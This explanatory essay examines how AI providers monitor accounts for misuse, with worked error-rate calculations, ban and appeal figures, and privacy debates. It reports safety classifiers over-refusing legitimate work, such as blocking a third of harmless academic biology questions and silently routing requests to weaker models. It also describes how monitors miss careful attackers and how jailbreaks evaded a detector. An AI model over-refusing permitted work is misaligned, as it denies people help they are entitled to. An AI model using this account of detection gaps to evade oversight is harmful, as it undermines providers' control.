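Specialist investigators handle cases too complex for routine review. At Anthropic, they get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. They also look for sudden spikes in an account's activity and follow social media and hacker forums. They reconstruct what the user did, identify who is responsible if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. OpenAI similarly looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", according to its October 2025 report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

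Investigators can compare conversations with events outside the service. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, the operators used ChatGPT accounts for advertisements and translation, while an API customer ran an automated chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. OpenAI banned the accounts and the API customer together. Some of the users had asked for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer", which made them easier to identify.

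Outside evidence also has limits. In a June 2026 report, OpenAI described ChatGPT accounts whose text and cartoons appeared on X in posts from accounts that were probably fake. It then connected these posts to a second set of X accounts, which claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of the second set had posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI called the connection likely because the second set repeatedly promoted the first set's posts, and accounts from both sets had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI had an interest in this finding, since it was the target of the claims about leaked data. But it was more cautious elsewhere in the report, judging that shared images were not enough to prove a connection with an earlier operation.

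Investigators also have to consider whether a key was stolen. Anthropic found that extortionists had used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### End users behind an API customer

API customers can send hashed identifiers for their end users, but these don't fully hide who the users are. The same email address always produces the same hash, so anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match, unless the customer mixes in a secret value before hashing.

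The identifier's stability depends on how the app creates it. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests sending a session identifier, so someone who returns the next day may look like a new user. If two apps create identifiers differently, a person who uses both will have two, and the provider cannot combine that person's activity using the identifiers alone. A user whom OpenAI has blocked could also open a new account in the same app and receive a new identifier. OpenAI tells developers to prevent this, so developers must do part of the account linking.

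Some apps reach the model through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. OpenRouter, a gateway, warns its customers that requests without an identifier share one identity. One person's violation can then get the customer's whole account blocked.

Microsoft gives its business customers a summary of potentially abusive end users, separate from its own abuse monitoring. This summary also depends on such identifiers.

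### Identity checks and age prediction

All these techniques track accounts or codes, while an identity check is meant to establish which person is behind them. Anthropic may ask for one when a user tries to access certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks" or for other safety and compliance reasons. This wording is so broad that a user may not know what prompted a request.

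Persona, an outside company, runs the check, which requires a physical document, not a photocopy or a digital ID. Anyone acting for an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Persona keeps the images of the document and any selfie, and Anthropic can consult the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Users who fail can try again several times.

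OpenAI also uses identity verification to decide who may use its models for riskier cybersecurity work. Verification alone does not give access to the most specialised models, and OpenAI limits each approval to a particular person or service, using a particular model and product. A successful check shows that someone with a valid document completed it, but not who will use the account later or for what purpose.

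Age prediction infers a user's age from the account's activity. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists as signals the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the hours of use and patterns of use over time. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. The prediction can change, and it can override the date of birth the user entered. OpenAI does not disclose how much each signal counts. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the protections for teenagers.

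An adult's account can easily show the signals of a teenager. If a father lets his daughter use his account for homework every afternoon, some of the activity on it is hers. If OpenAI then moved the account into the version for teenagers, it would email him and offer him a way to verify his age through Persona, which asks for a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI receives his date of birth or an estimate of his age, but no images. Once he has verified his age, OpenAI makes no further age predictions about the account.

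The same mistake would have worse consequences for him at Anthropic, because Claude is only for adults. The company announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and automatically deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo. It also relies on app stores' findings about users' ages, which the stores must verify in some American states. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the mobile app blocks anyone the store has identified as a minor.

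### How the providers compare

The four providers with the most public documentation describe broadly similar systems, but in different detail.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | Microsoft (Azure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of content | Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists | Several Claude-based classifiers at once, and image hashes | Automated scans for prohibited uses | Classifiers that assign categories and severity |
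| Activity over time | History of violations; thresholds for API organisations | Thresholds for API accounts; summaries of a user's history | Manual review of consistently suspicious projects | Detection of recurring content and behaviour |
| End users of API customers | Optional identifier | Optional identifier | None described in the monitoring policy | Optional identifier |
| Main gaps in disclosure | Weight of each signal; method of linking accounts | Thresholds; contents of metadata and fingerprints | What counts as "consistently" suspicious | Thresholds for a pattern of abuse |

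Anthropic has published far more than Google about reading long histories. This does not prove that Anthropic monitors users more strictly, because Google may use similar methods without describing them.

Much less is public about other companies. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lists Meta among the providers that can receive identifiers for end users. This suggests that Meta can act against individual users of an app, but it does not show how Meta judges them. xAI, the developer of Grok, does not appear to have published a comparable description.

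Whether a provider can monitor someone using an open-weight model depends on who runs the model. If Marta downloads it and runs it on her own computer, no provider receives her requests. If she rents access from a hosting company, that company processes her requests and could monitor her as OpenAI does. The host decides whether to do so, since the model's developer may never see the traffic.

### What a provider can do to an account

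Some measures affect only one reply. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude mid-conversation, for example when a classifier flags a possible request for spam or malware, or it can stop the reply. OpenAI can hold back a reply to an API customer's end user while it runs further checks, and the user may notice only a delay.

A provider can also switch the user to a weaker model. When a classifier blocks a Fable model from answering a request about offensive hacking, much of biology or some kinds of AI development, Anthropic's apps by default send the request to a less capable Opus model. The user sees a notice. Although the screening is per-message, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same check again if the blocked request is still in the conversation.

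In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Fable 5, a document about the model's safety, that it would silently send some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. After researchers objected, Anthropic agreed to make the switch visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. Users who do not know about a switch cannot contest it and may blame the better model for the weaker one's mistakes. During its extra safety checks, OpenAI may let users choose to retry with a faster, less capable model, and it says this control will not switch models silently.

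Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, including those that its biology and distillation classifiers stop. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. People who send thousands of variations of a forbidden request have to pay for the blocked attempts, but biologists also have to pay when the classifier blocks a legitimate question by mistake.

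Measures against the account itself begin with warnings and limits. Anthropic can turn off computer use for an account that shows signs of misuse while leaving the rest of the service available. That option would suit a case like Marta's if the reviewer remained unsure. Google may first contact a developer to ask what the project is for, then limit or suspend access. As a last resort, it may close the developer's access to the Gemini API "and other Google services". Google does not say which services, so a developer cannot tell whether a violation in one project could also end their access to email.

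Providers don't have to take these measures in order. A ban that extends to a user's other accounts is only as accurate as the links between them. If a reviewer decided that Marta's clicking was fraud, and the provider mistook her colleague's account for a second one of hers, the colleague could lose access before anyone had read anything the colleague had written.

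## How accurate the monitoring is

How often a provider bans innocent people depends on how accurate its detectors are, how rare violators are among its users, and how many times it checks each user.

### Why false flags outnumber true ones

If a provider has 100 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 belongs to a violator, an automated system with 90% recall flags 9,000 of the 10,000 violators. If the system also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags about 100,000 of the 99.99 million innocent accounts. Only 9,000 of the roughly 109,000 flagged accounts then belong to violators, a precision of about 8%.

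If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). The provider in the example could truthfully say that its system wrongly flags only one innocent account in a thousand, even though about eleven in twelve of the accounts it flags are innocent.

Human review greatly improves precision. If reviewers uphold 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, they will correctly flag 8,100 violators and wrongly flag about 5,000 innocent users, which raises precision to about 62%. The table shows the same calculation for a much more common violation and a much rarer one.

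| Base rate | Violators | True flags | False flags | Precision before review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | about 100,000 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% | 1.6% |

About 1 in 100 accounts might be opened from unsupported countries, while 1 in a million might belong to someone preparing a chemical attack. With equally good tools for detecting both, the provider would almost always be right when it flagged an account for its location, but nearly all the accounts it flagged for attack preparation would be false positives. A single precision figure for all its bans would mostly reflect the common violations.

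The provider needs much stronger evidence when violations are rare. In the example, the system is 900 times more likely to flag a violator than an innocent user (0.9 divided by 0.001), and reviewers are 18 times more likely to uphold a true flag than a false one (0.9 divided by 0.05), so a violator is 16,200 times more likely to be banned than an innocent user. If only one user in a million is a violator, that ratio would have to be about 60 times higher, or about a million, for half the bans to be correct. Another score from a similar classifier is unlikely to raise it that much, but a specific link to a past act, such as phishing messages from the user's own email address, might.

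The calculation also assumes that reviewers make different mistakes from the system. A reviewer who reads only the excerpts that set off the classifier may misread them in the same way. If reviewers upheld 30% of the false flags instead of 5%, precision at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 would be 21%. Reading 109,000 flagged histories for ten minutes each would take about 18,000 hours, so the provider has a financial reason to show its reviewers less.

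### How false flags build up

The false-positive rate in that example applied once to each account. Many classifiers instead check every exchange, so false flags build up for heavy users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent exchanges, and its errors are independent, an innocent user with 1,000 exchanges has a 63% chance of at least one false flag and about an 8% chance of three or more. If a provider reviewed every user with at least three flags, it would review about 8 million out of 100 million such users.

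If the threshold were raised to ten flags, only about 11 of those 100 million users would reach it through false flags alone, under the same assumptions. Reaching it would therefore seem to be near-proof of guilt.

Real errors are not independent, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake about the same kind of material. Suppose 99% of innocent users never confuse the classifier, while the other 1% do work that resembles misuse and have a tenth of their exchanges wrongly flagged. The average rate is still 0.1%, but now a million innocent people have about 100 false flags each, and everybody else has none. A rate of one in ten is plausible for such people, since most monitors tested on innocent "twins" did worse.

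Repeated flags are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they can share a cause. If a recruiter pasted in hackers' résumés forty times, the classifier might produce forty flags, all from one misunderstanding. A second flag adds more evidence when it comes from a different source, such as a payment record or a victim's complaint that points to the same account. False flags also cluster on certain users, so the average false-positive rate overstates the risk of being wrongly flagged for most users and greatly understates it for security testers and toxicologists.

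### What the system misses

In the first example, the system misses 1,000 violators and the reviewers clear another 900, so 19% of violators keep their accounts. A provider can miss fewer violators by lowering the threshold for flagging accounts. If that raised recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the system would flag 500 more violators and 400,000 more innocent accounts, or 800 for each additional violator.

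Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm and on what happens to flagged accounts. Eight hundred extra automated checks that nobody notices do little harm if they help find one extortionist, but eight hundred bans do a lot of harm just to find one spammer. A provider therefore has good reason to use a low threshold for closer monitoring and a much higher one for bans.

A system with high overall recall can also miss the most harmful violators. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 violators are careful professionals, and the system catches only 10 of them. If it catches 8,990 of the other 9,900, its overall recall is still 90%. The 90 professionals it misses might do more damage than all the careless violators the provider bans.

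Missed violations are harder to count than wrongful bans because a violator who keeps an account has no reason to complain. A provider usually learns of a missed violation from a victim, the police or the press, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's second account. It can estimate how many others it missed only by testing.

### Tests of single messages

Most published figures concern single messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra gave substantive answers to 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio counted any reply without a substantive answer as a refusal, so the figures combine the model's own refusals with the effect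 of the classifiers.

OpenAI tests its misuse monitor separately, on borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigators and invented examples. This deliberately difficult mix is useful for comparing an old monitor with a new one, but it cannot show the monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are far rarer.

In the same system card, OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where the same knowledge serves attack and defence. It expects to flag some valuable defensive work but gives no error rate. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse more for accounts it considers high-risk, so even without a ban, a defender wrongly judged high-risk may be refused help with ordinary security work.

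Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, and in its tests the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. If it catches all of those that the old version caught, at least about 85% of the original blocks were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. Anthropic does not give the recall of either version, so outsiders cannot tell what the new one lets through.

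When an individual known as seconds0 tested Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Both figures can be true because Anthropic's covers sessions on every subject and includes correct blocks, while seconds0 asked only harmless academic questions. A biology student at launch probably saw a rate much closer to seconds0's.

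Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. It chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at hacking. A provider may therefore accept more false positives as its models become more dangerous, even while its classifiers improve.

### Tests of sessions and longer histories

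A session may contain hundreds of messages, so a test of whole sessions comes closer to measuring what happens to an account. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a small detector that reads the internal activity of Beam, a model made by the researchers' company, Reflection AI. The detector carries information forward as a session continues. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult test set. These two rates cannot be used together in the precision formula because the first is a share of passages and the second is a share of sessions.

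The detector flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, or about 18. At that rate, a developer with 200 such sessions a year would have a two-in-three chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. A stricter threshold cut the rate to 0.09%, which would lower the developer's yearly risk to about 17%. In a separate test on 1,000 harmful requests, the stricter threshold reduced the share the detector caught from 78.7% to 67.6%.

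Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards. Without the detector, 8.27% of attempts succeeded. With it, only 0.56% succeeded without being flagged. But a persistent attacker needs only one success, and for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks at least one successful attack still went unflagged, compared with 77 tasks without the detector. The attackers had no feedback from the detector when they prepared their attempts, so attackers who could study it would probably do better.

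The published accuracy excludes some of the hardest cases. A language model labelled each test passage by working through a series of policy questions. If it was unsure in a way that could change the verdict, the passage received no label and was not counted. These ambiguous passages are the ones most likely to need human review in practice.

Heavy use can itself look suspicious. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a study of a detector for people who copy a model's knowledge by asking it many questions, simulated 500 innocent sessions of 50 medical questions each. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of them at one threshold and 1.3% at a higher one. The innocent users who came closest to a still higher threshold were those asking for definitions in quick succession, as students do before an exam.

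*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tests a system, also called Magnet, that lists what a user has obtained from the model across separate sessions. The system flags the user once the list covers enough of the parts of a known attack. On 336 scenarios, a detector that checked each session separately had a precision of 96.2% but a recall of only 44.6%. Magnet had a recall of 75%, and its other scores imply a precision of about 95%.

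That precision would be much lower in real traffic, where attacks are rarer. The researchers balanced the test between attacks and harmless histories. Magnet missed a quarter of the attacks and, if half the scenarios were attacks, wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 accounts belonged to a violator, a detector with those rates would have a precision of about 0.2%. The test conditions were also favourable, because each attacker kept to a single account and experts had listed the parts of the attacks in advance.

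A system can achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) tested language models on records of user activity from a computer network. For the four users with the most data, the system caught between 80 and 87% of malicious periods, with a precision of 29 to 47%. One of these users had 751 periods of activity, 520 of them innocent. The reported rates imply that the system flagged at least 85% of the innocent periods and that its precision was slightly lower than random selection would have achieved.

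### Bans, appeals and overturns

Unlike these experiments, Anthropic's half-yearly figures describe what happened to real accounts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturns per 100 appeals | Overturns per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
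| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold, overturned bans rose about twenty-fivefold, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. These figures could reflect more bans of innocent people, more generous reviewers, or one large wave of mistaken bans that accounts for much of the rise.

The appeal figures don't show what share of bans were wrong, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Anthropic overturned 10.6% of the appealed bans. If the other bans were wrong as often, it would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. That estimate is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, 0.37% of all bans would have been wrong. That is probably too low, because some innocent people give up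 or never learn that they can appeal.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 5% of the roughly 356,000 appeals that did not succeed, another 18,000 innocent users would have stayed banned. Some overturns, on the other hand, may be second chances for people who did break a rule. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period. (Social media platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission, and that is no more an error rate than Anthropic's 10.6%.)

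The total also mixes bans for misuse, fraud and location. Someone who loses 5,000 fraudulent accounts is unlikely to appeal each ban, so banning a large network of such accounts lowers the number of overturns per ban without making the treatment of ordinary users more accurate. The most serious categories are probably a tiny part of the total. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, and even if every report had led to a separate ban, those bans would be about 0.13% of the 11.4 million.

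In February and August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. In January 2026, it widened the description to include breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions. Either Anthropic began to count more kinds of ban, or it had always counted them and changed only the description. The change cannot by itself explain the jump in 2026, because the wider description already applied to the 1.45 million bans of the previous half-year.

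The number of bans is also a poor measure of how many violators the monitoring misses. Without knowing how many violators use Claude, nobody can tell whether 11.4 million is most of them or a small share. Even comparing bans with appeals is harder for OpenAI, because its main transparency page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but not for bans, appeals or overturned bans.

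### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires providers to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation and on account terminations, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. Kieran Maynard, who wrote a guide to these reports, says that one table in the standard template gives accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language.

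OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions, such as removing a shared link and closing the account, and that OpenAI counts each one. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, so treating every suspension as a lost account would overstate the number of people shut out. If the warnings were more accurate than the bans, the combined accuracy figure would also make the bans look more accurate than they are. The report covers only users in the EU, and its list of services includes ChatGPT and the video generator Sora but not the API.

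Anthropic's report for May to December 2025 is narrower still, because only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Anthropic adds that the templates' format does not always suit a service like Claude. The Commission designed them for platforms, where a moderator judges a post that is still there to read. An account ban may rest on months of conversations and a shared payment card, with no obvious single item to mark as right or wrong.

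In its report for 2024, OpenAI included a section on accuracy and "possible rate of error" but gave no error rate there. It said that internal experts regularly checked the moderators' work, and that a new classifier had improved by 42% on a measure combining precision and recall. This relative gain doesn't show how accurate the classifier became, since a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 and a rise from 0.60 to 0.85 are both about 42%. The classifier also judged text and images, including customised versions of ChatGPT that users wanted to share, rather than whole accounts.

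### Age prediction

Age prediction looks for a much larger group than the search for attackers does. If 10 million of 100 million accounts belonged to teenagers, and a system recognised 90% of them but misclassified 5% of adults, it would put 9 million teenagers and 4.5 million adults under the teenage restrictions. Two-thirds of its decisions to restrict an account would be right, compared with 8% in the first example. But the number of people wrongly flagged would be 45 times as high as in that example, and a million teenagers would still have the adult version.

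These rates are invented, and OpenAI does not appear to have published real ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has classified some adults as teenagers, but it is impossible to tell from complaints how often this happens. OpenAI restricts accounts when in doubt, which protects more children but misclassifies more adults. It also updates its predictions, so an adult it classified correctly in January might lose the adult version in June.

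OpenAI could measure these errors more easily than almost any other kind of account-level error, because a user's age is a definite fact. It could run the prediction on accounts whose owners have already verified their age, without acting on the result, and count the mistakes. The share of restricted users who later prove that they are adults would be a worse measure, because it misses adults who don't mind the restrictions or who refuse to share their passport.

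### How an audit could measure account-level error

For misuse, an audit would first have to establish which bans were right. It could draw a random sample of banned accounts, whether or not their owners appealed, and give reviewers each account's full history and the evidence that linked it to others. It should mix in accounts that the provider never banned, without telling the reviewers which is which, so that they do not assume guilt. Two reviewers should judge each case separately. Their rate of disagreement would show how much of the apparent error comes from uncertainty about the rules.

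An audit would not need a large sample. If it examined 1,000 bans and found 3% of them wrongful, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But it would need a separate sample for each ground for banning, since 1,000 bans drawn from Anthropic's total might include only one or two for the most serious offences. Auditors would also have to contact some users, for example to see the contract that authorised a security test.

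Misses are much harder to measure. In the first example, the system misses 1,000 violators among nearly 100 million unflagged accounts, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of those accounts at random to find one. They could focus on accounts that scored just below the threshold, but they would then miss violators who seem entirely ordinary. Testers can also open accounts and carry out known kinds of misuse, including some spread across several accounts. This gives a definite figure for recall, but only for the tricks the testers think of.

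Auditors can also estimate how many violators go undetected by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose classifiers find 800 violators, investigators working from outside tips find 600, and 480 appear on both lists. The investigators have found 60% of the violators on the classifiers' list. If they also found 60% of all violators, there are about 1,000 in total, and about 80 are on neither list. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same people, as is likely with violators who are careful professionals.

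All of this requires access to the evidence, which outside reviewers often lack. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed to review the decision independently. ChatGPT may become an exception. The European Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, which brings yearly independent audits and allows regulators to demand data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* says these duties begin to apply in January 2027. The audits test compliance with the Digital Services Act, so an auditor could approve OpenAI's procedures for bans without measuring how many bans were right.

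## What monitoring does to users' privacy

A reviewer who reads more of an account's history is less likely to mistake a novelist's questions about poison for a real threat, but also learns more about the novelist. How much that matters depends on what the intrusion is. People who object to monitoring may object to a machine scanning their messages, to a person reading them, or to the provider inferring things about them, such as their age, their identity, an illness or how dangerous they are. They may also object to holding back because they fear one of these.

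### Four cases

If a woman asks a chatbot about a rash and every classifier gives the conversation a low score, a machine has scanned her message, but nobody has read it and the provider has inferred very little about her. The provider infers more if it also uses the topic to predict her age, as OpenAI does with general topics of conversation, even though her conversation wasn't flagged. She may also have left out an embarrassing symptom if she knew about the scan.

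Monitoring poses a greater risk to patients who describe violent thoughts. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love, which horrify them and which they have no intention of acting on. A classifier may well flag such a conversation, and a reviewer would then have to decide whether the patient is dangerous. Having a stranger read the conversation may humiliate the patient even if the reviewer dismisses the flag. Wrongly judging the patient dangerous does more harm, because it can lead to the loss of the account or a police response. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), police in Florida arrested a woman who had used Claude as a diary, after its safety systems reportedly flagged threats against a sheriff's office. Anthropic has not confirmed the case. Patients who foresee these risks may not tell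 anyone about their thoughts.

When a defence lawyer pastes a client's account of a stabbing into a chatbot, the main harm comes from a reviewer reading it. The reviewer would probably see that the lawyer is not the attacker, and so is unlikely to draw a damaging conclusion. But the secrets belong to the client, who may not know that the lawyer uses a chatbot.

Account monitoring can expose a journalist's source even if nobody reads what either of them wrote. Suppose a journalist opens an account under a pseudonym to analyse leaked documents, and her source uses the same service from the same network address. A system that links accounts could connect the two from technical records alone. The source may also refuse to talk after hearing which tools she uses, so monitoring can deter people other than the account holder.

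### What people tell chatbots, and what they hold back

Users disclose a great deal of personal information to chatbots. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that a classifier found explicit personal health information in about 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Roughly two-thirds of those disclosures were low-risk details, such as lifestyle tracking. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), which counts individual messages, reports that a language model found personal information of some kind in 428,865 of them, or 34.5%. Personal information kept appearing in later conversations, so a provider that looks further back will usually learn more.

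*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users. Of these, 47% had sought health and wellness advice, 35.3% had discussed their finances, 26.7% had sought mental health support and 12.7% had sought legal guidance. They reported much less sexual role-play than studies of actual conversations have found, so surveys may understate the uses that people would least like a reviewer to see.

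Some of the information in users' conversations concerns other people. Anyone who asks for a translation of a private letter, for example, also exposes whoever wrote it. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation tasks and 16% of code-editing tasks in real conversations. Removing names would help only partly, because the conversations also contained detailed accounts of sexual preferences and drug habits, which a search for names and addresses would miss.

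It is less clear whether monitoring makes people more careful. The interviewees in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the conversation felt private and free of judgement. Those who knew more about companies' data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a similar result from messaging platforms such as Discord and WhatsApp. Many people underestimated what a chatbot in a group chat could access, and even well-informed users usually kept using it because it was useful.

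Some users feel watched. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), seven participants worried about how platforms monitored and used their data, and one feared "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction". But some of this worry came from human moderators who appeared unannounced in live rooms and Discord communities, which are more public than a conversation with a chatbot.

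None of this work can measure how much people hold back. Conversation logs contain only what people typed, and interviews with current users leave out people who have stopped using the product. An experiment could show a clear notice about monitoring to a random half of a chatbot's users and compare what the two halves then asked, but researchers do not appear to have published one.

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the press revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Traffic fell by about 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a paper on police referrals, cites the study. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier may have temporarily raised interest in these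 articles, which would exaggerate the fall. The readers were also reacting to sudden news about a government, while chatbot users face routine checks by a company. But a conversation reveals far more than a page view, which could make chatbot users more cautious. The study makes some self-censorship among them plausible, but it doesn't measure how much.

Withholding details from a chatbot is riskier for some questions than for others. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health often made decisions based on the answers alone. A woman who leaves out a detail for fear of being flagged may act on worse advice.

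### Is a scan without a reader an intrusion?

Researchers and companies often present automated analysis as a way to protect privacy. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers ran classifiers over users' conversations to study their emotional content, and described their methods as preserving users' privacy. The argument behind this view runs as follows:

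1. People lose privacy only when somebody gains access to private information and understands it.
2. A classifier understands nothing.
3. Nobody reads a conversation that the classifier does not flag.
4. So scanning takes no privacy from people whose conversations raise no flag.

Automated monitoring systems can keep records, alert strangers and lock users out of their accounts. A Google executive's comparison from the early days of Gmail leaves this out. When the company scanned emails to choose adverts, the executive said that worrying about it was like worrying about "your dog seeing you naked", according to Science Friday's *The Problem With Computer Surveillance*.

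That difference counts against the first premise. Chopra and White, in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, argue that what matters is what the machine is able and empowered to do, and that it is irrelevant whether a person also had access. A commentator in The Register (2004) similarly argued of Gmail that a computer invades privacy when it learns the contents of a message and acts on them, though he accepted spam filtering because he had agreed to it. A defender of the first premise can reply that this is a complaint about power, and that surveillance can be wrong without reducing anyone's privacy. That may be right by definition, but it doesn't change the ban the user faces.

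The second premise has become harder to defend since 2004, because Anthropic's models now write reports on what a user seems to be doing. An employee who opens a report will understand the user, though philosophers may doubt that the model does.

The third premise is false for some services. OpenAI reportedly pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations in order to evaluate its models, not to catch violators (Constantin, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI anonymises the conversations but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, 2026). Even where a provider opens only flagged conversations, innocent users cannot know in advance whether theirs will be flagged by mistake.

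The argument is strongest for per-message screening that immediately discards both the text and the score. Account-level monitoring cannot work that way, because it has to keep something from each exchange to compare with the next.

Civil-liberties groups reject the argument more broadly. The ACLU, an American group, says that whether a computer or a human does the scrutinising is not the most important question. *Automate and chill*, by Britain's Open Rights Group, points out that European data-protection law does not distinguish between the two.

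The argument that exposure to a machine alone is no loss of privacy can also protect users. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, but people can lose its protection for information they have disclosed to someone else. According to *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, American courts have begun to treat automated systems as equivalent to human beings for this purpose, without discussing why. The article argues that exposure to a machine alone should not count as a loss of privacy, and adds that internet users themselves distinguish sharply between machines and people. If so, the Constitution can still protect messages that only a classifier has processed, and American users might lose that protection if courts rejected the argument completely.

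### Do users consent by accepting the terms?

A provider might instead accept that monitoring intrudes, and answer that users agreed to it:

1. The terms tell users that the provider monitors accounts.
2. Users accept the terms freely.
3. Anyone who knows about a practice and freely accepts it consents to it.
4. So monitoring does not wrong the users.

The first premise is usually true, but the argument holds only if users know about the monitoring, and a sentence in a policy does not ensure that they do. A notice inside the product did inform at least one user of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes this user, who advised others to type nothing private into Bard because it displayed a notice that human reviewers processed conversations. Other users complained that ChatGPT had no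 similar warning.

Four Canadian regulators investigated how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). Three found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training on conversations, because the conversations could be sensitive and many users probably didn't know that human trainers might read them. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI gave enough information to account holders but not to people who used the free web version. These findings concerned training, and users probably have more reason to expect checks for abuse, but they still count against providers that treat users' silence as consent.

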